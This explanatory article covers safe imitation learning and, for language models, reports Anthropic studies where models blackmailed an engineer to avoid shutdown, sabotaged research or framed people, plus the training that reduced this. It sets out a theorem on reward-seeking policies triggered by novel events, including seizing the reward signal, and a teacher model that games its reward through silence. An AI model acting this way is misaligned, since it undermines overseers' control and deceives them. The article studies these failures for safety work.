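An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that should also earn reward when some actions are irreversible. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters hell in the "Heaven or Hell" problem therefore falls further behind the mentor for the rest of the run, even if it behaves perfectly there.

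The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the other from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. The algorithm never observes the risks, so its guarantee must hold for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalisation. In one such pattern, "catastrophe" means ending up where the mentor would not have gone, so the guarantee also limits the second part. Over T steps, the total lost reward is at most T + 1 times the limit on the shortfall. That limit approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too.

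The agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, but may need an enormous amount of time. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limits on questions and on lost reward after T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore shrinks only as roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and assumes five steps per second.

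| Numbers describing a situation, n | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Time until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 56 hours |
| 5 | 32% | 6,300 years |
| 10 | 53% | 63 trillion years |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might need to ask much less. But the number of stored answers it needs does grow quickly with the number of dimensions. An agent needs only a handful to have one within a tenth of a unit of every point on a line of length one, but in ten dimensions it needs billions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from an existing set of recordings, so that the agent doesn't have to learn every known case by asking. The driving logs and demonstrations that companies already have would suit this purpose.

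### Doing only what every plausible demonstrator might do

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help by comparing possible models of the demonstrator, rather than by measuring distance. The agent gives each model a probability, updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and considers only the most probable models. It sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest value that any of these models gives that action. These values usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

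For example, three models of a driver approaching a junction might remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Slow down | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Drive on | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask | – | – | – | 30% |

An agent that averaged three equally likely models would keep driving about 3% of the time, because it could not rule out Model 2. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that ordinary imitators have this problem in general. In a new setting, an imitator that reasons correctly must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them. The pessimistic imitator excludes an action if at least one leading model does.

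If the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. An event that the demonstrator would never cause therefore stays impossible. Rare events can become more common, because the demonstrator may also choose the actions that cause them when the agent asks for help. If the agent asks 30% of the time, an action can become up to 1.3 times as likely at that step, and these factors multiply over a long run.

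Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on this growth. The less likely an event would have been under the demonstrator, the lower the limit on its probability under the imitator. They also prove that the agent's probability of asking for help approaches zero. They assume only that the environment does not treat the imitator and the demonstrator differently, and their results do not require resetting it.

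The limit is very loose, however. Suppose there are two possible actions, the agent initially gives the true model of the demonstrator a probability of 1%, and it considers enough models to have at least a 99% chance of always keeping the true one among them. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem usefully limits only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10<sup>−7,000,000</sup>, which in practice are events the demonstrator would never cause. Even these are possible in the remaining 1% of cases, in which the agent has stopped considering the true model.

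The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation. It learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Its list held about half a million models. In 20 trials, it asked for help on an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 choices, or 4%, and no client left.

Nobody knows how to compute the method for anything as complicated as a human driver. The list of models must also include the real demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. Several trained networks might stand in for the leading models, but the 2024 paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. Using them there would require a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

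#### Doing better than the adviser

An agent that only imitates can hardly outperform its mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that an agent can do better if it also plans for reward. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its adviser behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under *every* hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it lets the adviser act.

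The adviser must never fall into a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn. In each state, the adviser must also choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. An adviser who picks at random among several safe routes would qualify. The agent uses the adviser's choices to learn which routes are safe, then works out for itself which is fastest.

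The adviser rarely has to act. Planning 10,000 times as far ahead requires only about ten times as many handovers, and the average loss compared with the best possible policy becomes ten times smaller. But these rates assume a fixed, finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of states. A car with cameras almost never sees the same image twice, and Plaut and colleagues introduced a measure of similarity to deal with such cases.

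### What if the mentor is busy or wrong?

All of these theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent's next step. If the agent takes five steps a second, the mentor has a fifth of a second to answer. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand a scene, a car at 110 km/h will travel about 300 metres before the operator answers.

Operators may also be busy. The imaginary fleet of 4,000 cars in the Good–Turing example met about eight unseen kinds of situation every minute. If each led to a two-minute request, 16 operators would be busy on average. Requests would also arrive in clusters, since one unexpected road closure can lead many cars to request help at once.

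The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so the agent can inherit a mentor's fatal mistakes. Plaut and colleagues write that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no such mentor. This is hard to meet because the agent asks for help in the strangest situations, where people also have the least practice. The police cars weaving across the road confused Hogan at first, although slowing down turned out to be right.

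The measure of similarity is even harder to get right. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that are 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat these spots as very different. Wet tarmac and black ice pose the same problem for a car, because they look alike but require different driving. The algorithm needs exact distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. Even a detector that recognised 99% of the fleet's unseen situations would miss about 115 a day, and the cars would not ask for help in those. Many of them would be harmless, but nobody could tell in advance which ones were dangerous.

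### Finding a safe place to wait

An agent that asks for help still has to do something while it waits for an answer. A robot arm holding a sock can usually stop safely, but a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash, and a hospital system that withholds its advice may delay urgent treatment.

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 110 km/h meets something unfamiliar and stops in its lane. Behind it, a van is following a lorry at the same speed. The lorry swerves around the car, and the van's driver first sees the car from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the van needs about 113 metres to stop, so it hits the car at about 77 km/h.

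The car could pull onto the hard shoulder instead, if there is one. If this takes ten seconds at full speed, the alarm has to sound at least 300 metres before the danger. An alarm that sounds when the wheels begin to slip is far too late. The car may also no longer be able to change lanes safely in the unfamiliar situation. On black ice, changing lanes can start a skid, and near roadworks, people may be standing on the shoulder. Slowing down gradually with the hazard lights on gives other drivers more time to react, but doesn't help if the danger is close.

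Engineers therefore have to test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it, as thoroughly as they test ordinary driving. They can also have the car ask for help sooner, for example by waiting in a side street before it joins the motorway while a person checks a report of ice or a closed lane ahead. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks only at random times or when the present situation is unfamiliar, so it would usually drive on if the slip road were familiar.

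## Do language models learn safe conduct from demonstrations?

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mostly by copying text that people wrote. A chatbot that doesn't know what to do can ask a question or decline to answer, with less risk than a car stopping on a motorway. But more and more of these models also run commands and send messages, and then a pause or a mistake can matter as much as it does on the road.

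### Text as a series of actions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. In *pretraining*, the network learns to give a high probability to each token the writer chose. This is behaviour cloning with the log loss. *Supervised fine-tuning* repeats the process on a much smaller set of conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer would like.

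Part of the theory applies directly to language models. A model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match a writer exactly, and the results about tiny steering errors that grow exponentially do not apply. The log-loss bound fits less well because it assumes a deterministic demonstrator, and writers continue the same sentence in many ways. When demonstrators vary, the gap between the model's performance and theirs can grow with the square of the text's length. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap grows only in proportion to the length if, roughly speaking, a wrong choice can be corrected with little loss.

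A language model can often correct its mistakes in a chat. For example, it can make an error in the third line of a calculation and fix it in the sixth. But it may also build on the error, because it is now continuing a text that contains one, and good training texts contain few errors. Language model researchers call this kind of distribution shift *exposure bias*.

Tools make the problem worse. A chatbot's next state is the old text plus the token it just wrote, but when an agent runs a command, the next state also includes whatever the computer returns, such as an error message or the contents of a folder the agent had partly emptied earlier. Skilled programmers rarely leave folders in that condition, so recordings of their work contain few examples. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. As on the cliff road, a demonstrator who takes over afterwards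 can't repair the damage, so in these cases DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old bound for cloning.

A developer can also cause a distribution shift by using a model for a new kind of task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour in its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough when models were used mainly for chat, but not when they were used as agents.

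### A teacher that grades the learner's own text

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In the simplest version, the student clones text that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. Training then makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rates as probable. As *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) explains, this supervises the student in the states it visits, which is also the idea behind DAgger.

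Labels from a teacher network are much easier to get than labels from a human driver, because the network can grade every token of thousands of texts. The student's mistakes are harmless as long as they are only text. But an agent has to run its commands to reach the states its own actions lead to, so its developers need a simulated computer that is realistic enough to learn from and that the agent can't escape.

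Many of these methods measure the difference between student and teacher with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some offline methods also use to stay close to a log. For whole texts it is

KL(π_S‖π_T) = E[ log( π_S(x) / π_T(x) ) ],

where E averages over texts x that the student writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the student often writes things that the teacher almost never would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

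The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose a teacher adds a safety warning to 20% of its answers about medicines, and a student that otherwise behaves the same never adds one. The divergence is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If another student instead invents a dose in 20% of its answers, and the teacher does so in one answer in 10,000, the divergence is 1.34 nats, six times as much. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the measure strongly penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but puts little direct pressure on the student to learn behaviour it never produces. Training with this measure should therefore be better at removing bad habits than at teaching rare good ones.

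The evidence is mixed on whether on-policy training is worth the extra time. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods score better than training on fixed texts but are usually slower, since the student has to generate its own texts. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) finds that carefully tuned training on teachers' texts passes on the skills of several teachers about as well as on-policy training does. It also cites earlier work in which plain cloning matched expert models when student and teacher had the same base model. The log-loss theorem makes this unsurprising, because a student built from the same network can probably represent its teacher. For agents, the same paper cites studies in which single tasks transferred well but performance fell when researchers combined tasks.

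The teacher may have little experience with the text it grades, because that text starts with another model's mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, address this by training the teacher first. They cut off the student's solutions at random points and use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue from there to a correct final answer. Students of these teachers scored higher on average on mathematics tests than students of teachers without this training. A human expert who corrects a learner may need similar practice, since a competent driver, for example, has little experience of handling a car that is already leaving the road.

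Instead of using a separate teacher, some developers show one copy of the model an expert's demonstration and have it grade another copy that hasn't seen it. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites evidence that this can leak answers and encourage the model to take shortcuts to rationalise a conclusion. Robots have a similar problem when they copy a demonstrator who could see something they can't.

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the final answer. Most questions of conduct have no such check, and a student that copies its teacher closely will also copy the teacher's bad judgement.

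### What do examples of good conduct teach?

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude behaved this way and what training would prevent it, including in untested situations.

They considered whether other parts of Claude's training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the safety training had a gap. On this account, Claude fell back on pretraining where the safety training gave too little guidance. It treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by imitating its pretraining texts, many of which are science fiction about AIs that turn on people, rather than examples of safe conduct. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the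 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

#### Training on the test

To add the missing demonstrations, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They made a second dataset by giving the AI extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its reasoning and respect established rules, and removing those instructions before training. In this dataset, the AI discussed the ethics of its choice more often. A third dataset put a person in the dilemma instead of the AI. The person asks for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI only gives advice.

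The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test; the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
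| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | – | 19% |

The second row is the most troubling for imitation learning, because the rate fell by less than a third even though every transcript showed the right action in a situation very like the test. The last two rows suggest that the quality of the answers was decisive, since most of the benefit disappeared without the last step of preparing the advice data. In that step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit.

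Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on a separate set of automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

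#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations in the usual sense. They had a model write documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and trained on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They then gave the models a small amount of general chat training. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted in models that went on to reinforcement learning.

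Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts from documents but habits from chats. A model that copies an assistant confidently stating information the model hasn't learned may learn to make things up. Similarly, a robot can copy a person's pause without learning what the person was waiting for.

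More varied exercises also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were no use for the task.

#### Why reasons might help

Fine-tuning on answers that include explanations is still behaviour cloning, because the model learns to produce the explanation along with the decision. But fewer rules fit the data when the reason is stated. Without a stated reason, an AI that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a rule against blackmail, a rule against threats in emails, or a rule that people with the authority to shut it down may do so. All three rules lead to the same action in the transcript but differ in cases outside the data, much as the drivers' detour did not show which patches of ground were forbidden.

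Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations can end up with different values. They first trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. The resulting values could differ depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

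However, a model that has learned to give good reasons may not act on them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the reasoning in the explanations users see, with the models' private reasoning switched off. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned some of the material as facts about someone else.

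#### How far does it carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues describe their results as encouraging and report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests of misbehaviour, but they say this does not guarantee safety in other situations. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models from one company, and they do not fully understand why the documents and stories work.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had already adopted the newer methods by then, so this is good evidence that they did not solve the problem. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models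 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's explanations may become a less reliable way to find out what it has learned.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But tests already existed for all of these failures, and the methods had to generalize less far than they would from chats to blackmail scenarios, or from any test to whatever situations an agent meets in use.

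### Keeping a reward-trained model close to an imitator

After fine-tuning, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that people or another model prefer. The reward is never exactly what the developers want, and a model trained hard enough on it can score well while behaving badly. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for departing from the imitative model it started from, called the *base policy*. As in some offline reinforcement learning, training subtracts a multiple of a divergence from the expected reward. Here the divergence is KL(π‖base), where π is the model being trained.

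This protects well against anything the base policy would almost never do. If the base policy would cause some event with probability q, a policy that always causes it has a divergence of at least log(1/q). The divergence is therefore at least 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and infinite for an impossible one. Some other measures of distance work much worse. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that with total variation distance, a common alternative, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

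A model kept close to the base policy can still be far from the people the policy learned from, because the policy only approximates them. Suppose a trusted demonstrator never takes some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent copy, with a divergence from demonstrator to imitator of just 0.01 nats. A reward-trained model that matches the imitator, and so also takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

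#### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues study how bad this can get when the imitator is an ideal reasoner. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the data. It first gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrator, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

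Let E be an event that has never happened before and has just occurred. Let U be the measure of total reward, h the history so far, ξ(h) the probability the imitator gave to that history, and v any value below the highest expected reward that a policy could get according to the imitator's predictions. The theorem says that some policy earns more than v while its divergence from the imitator, measured in bits over the whole remaining run, is less than

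d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises whatever is in brackets, and d is a small constant. "Add up the rewards" is a short program, and many new events are easy to describe. The last term is harder to interpret, but v can be chosen to keep it small. The limit does not depend on how safe the demonstrator was, or directly on how much data the imitator has seen.

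The proof pairs every program with a harmful counterpart. For example, an imitator might be trained on careful assistants' answers up to the end of 2026. One program that fits the data is "answer as a careful assistant would". Its counterpart is "answer as a careful assistant would until a message dated 2031 arrives, then do whatever earns the most reward". Both predict every recorded answer equally well, so the data never lowers the counterpart's weight relative to the original. The counterpart's only disadvantage is that it is slightly longer.

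Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits, an invented figure that is probably too low for a real program that searches for rewarding plans. Each twin then has about a millionth of the weight of its original. When the first message dated 2031 arrives, the imitator assigns the entire reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about one in a million. A model that follows the plan therefore has a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, whether the plan takes ten steps or ten million.

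More demonstrations barely help. They can rule out a twin only if its trigger occurs in the data, so the remaining triggers are events that have not yet occurred. As the data grows, the simplest of these events takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that enormous datasets do not contain.

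The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit, not that training will find it. The result is alarming if near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the model is capable enough to work that out. Developers could rule out such policies with a tight enough limit on total divergence, but that would also reduce how much the reward could improve the model in the ways they wanted.

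#### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in a written conversation. A second copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher received a higher reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more cheerful. They held the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

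The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing back. The program scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Short, empty turns also let the teacher collect more rewards in one conversation. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns, when it switched to silence, and staying silent after that used almost none of it. With an allowance of 20 nats, it also changed the line spacing to fit in still more turns.

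Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can consistently do something only if the base model would do it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than the limit was supposed to allow. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

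In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only that average could miss a switch to empty turns.

The experiment is small, and a teacher who says nothing is not a catastrophic outcome. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not test one step of the argument. The theorem concerns policies that are simple because they earn the most reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, which is that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever show, and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify that behaviour.

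#### Are real networks like the ideal imitator?

An ideal imitator assigns probability to a wide range of actions in new situations, but real networks can be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to copy demonstrations of simulated robot control. The networks output a bell curve over possible actions. The curve should have widened in situations unlike the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to a point.

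A KL penalty then has a different fault. It includes the squared distance between the new policy's average action and the imitator's, divided by twice the square of the curve's width, so a curve a tenth as wide makes this term a hundred times as large. In an unfamiliar state, the penalty therefore pulls the robot strongly towards the imitator's guess, which may be badly wrong, and training becomes slow and unstable.

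An overconfident imitator might happen to block the reward-seeking plans in the theorem, because it would give them almost no probability. But it would block a sensible response to the new situation just as firmly if that response differed from its guess. Rudner and colleagues fix their problem with a type of model that is more uncertain further from the data, which loosens the penalty there and lets the robot learn from reward. This works well if the reward is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has the most freedom where no demonstrator has shown what to do.

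Language models sample from a set of tokens rather than from a bell curve, so the robot result may not carry over to them. Mixtral, at least, assigned silence enough probability for the trained teacher to exploit. The theorem is best read as a warning rather than a prediction about any current model: better imitation in the Bayesian sense would not by itself make this safeguard reliable.

#### A more cautious base policy

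Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model of the demonstrator gives it. At the imaginary junction, an imitator that averaged the three models of the driver would drive on in 3.3% of cases. With that imitator as the base policy, an allowance of 3.4 nats would let a reward-trained car drive on every time. The pessimistic imitator gives driving on a probability of zero, so no finite allowance would let the car do it.

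The general proof is short. If the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The imitator's probability is in the denominator of a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, so the policy's divergence from the demonstrator can't be larger. Any limit on the first divergence therefore also limits the second.

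Keeping more models on the list makes it more likely that the true demonstrator stays among them, but leaves the agent with fewer permitted actions. In some states it may have none, and then it has to stop and ask a person. No leading language model is trained this way, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method at that scale. The method would also forbid useful actions that no demonstrator would take. Cohen and colleagues expect an agent built on it to do better than people, but not as well as one free to use any plan it could find.
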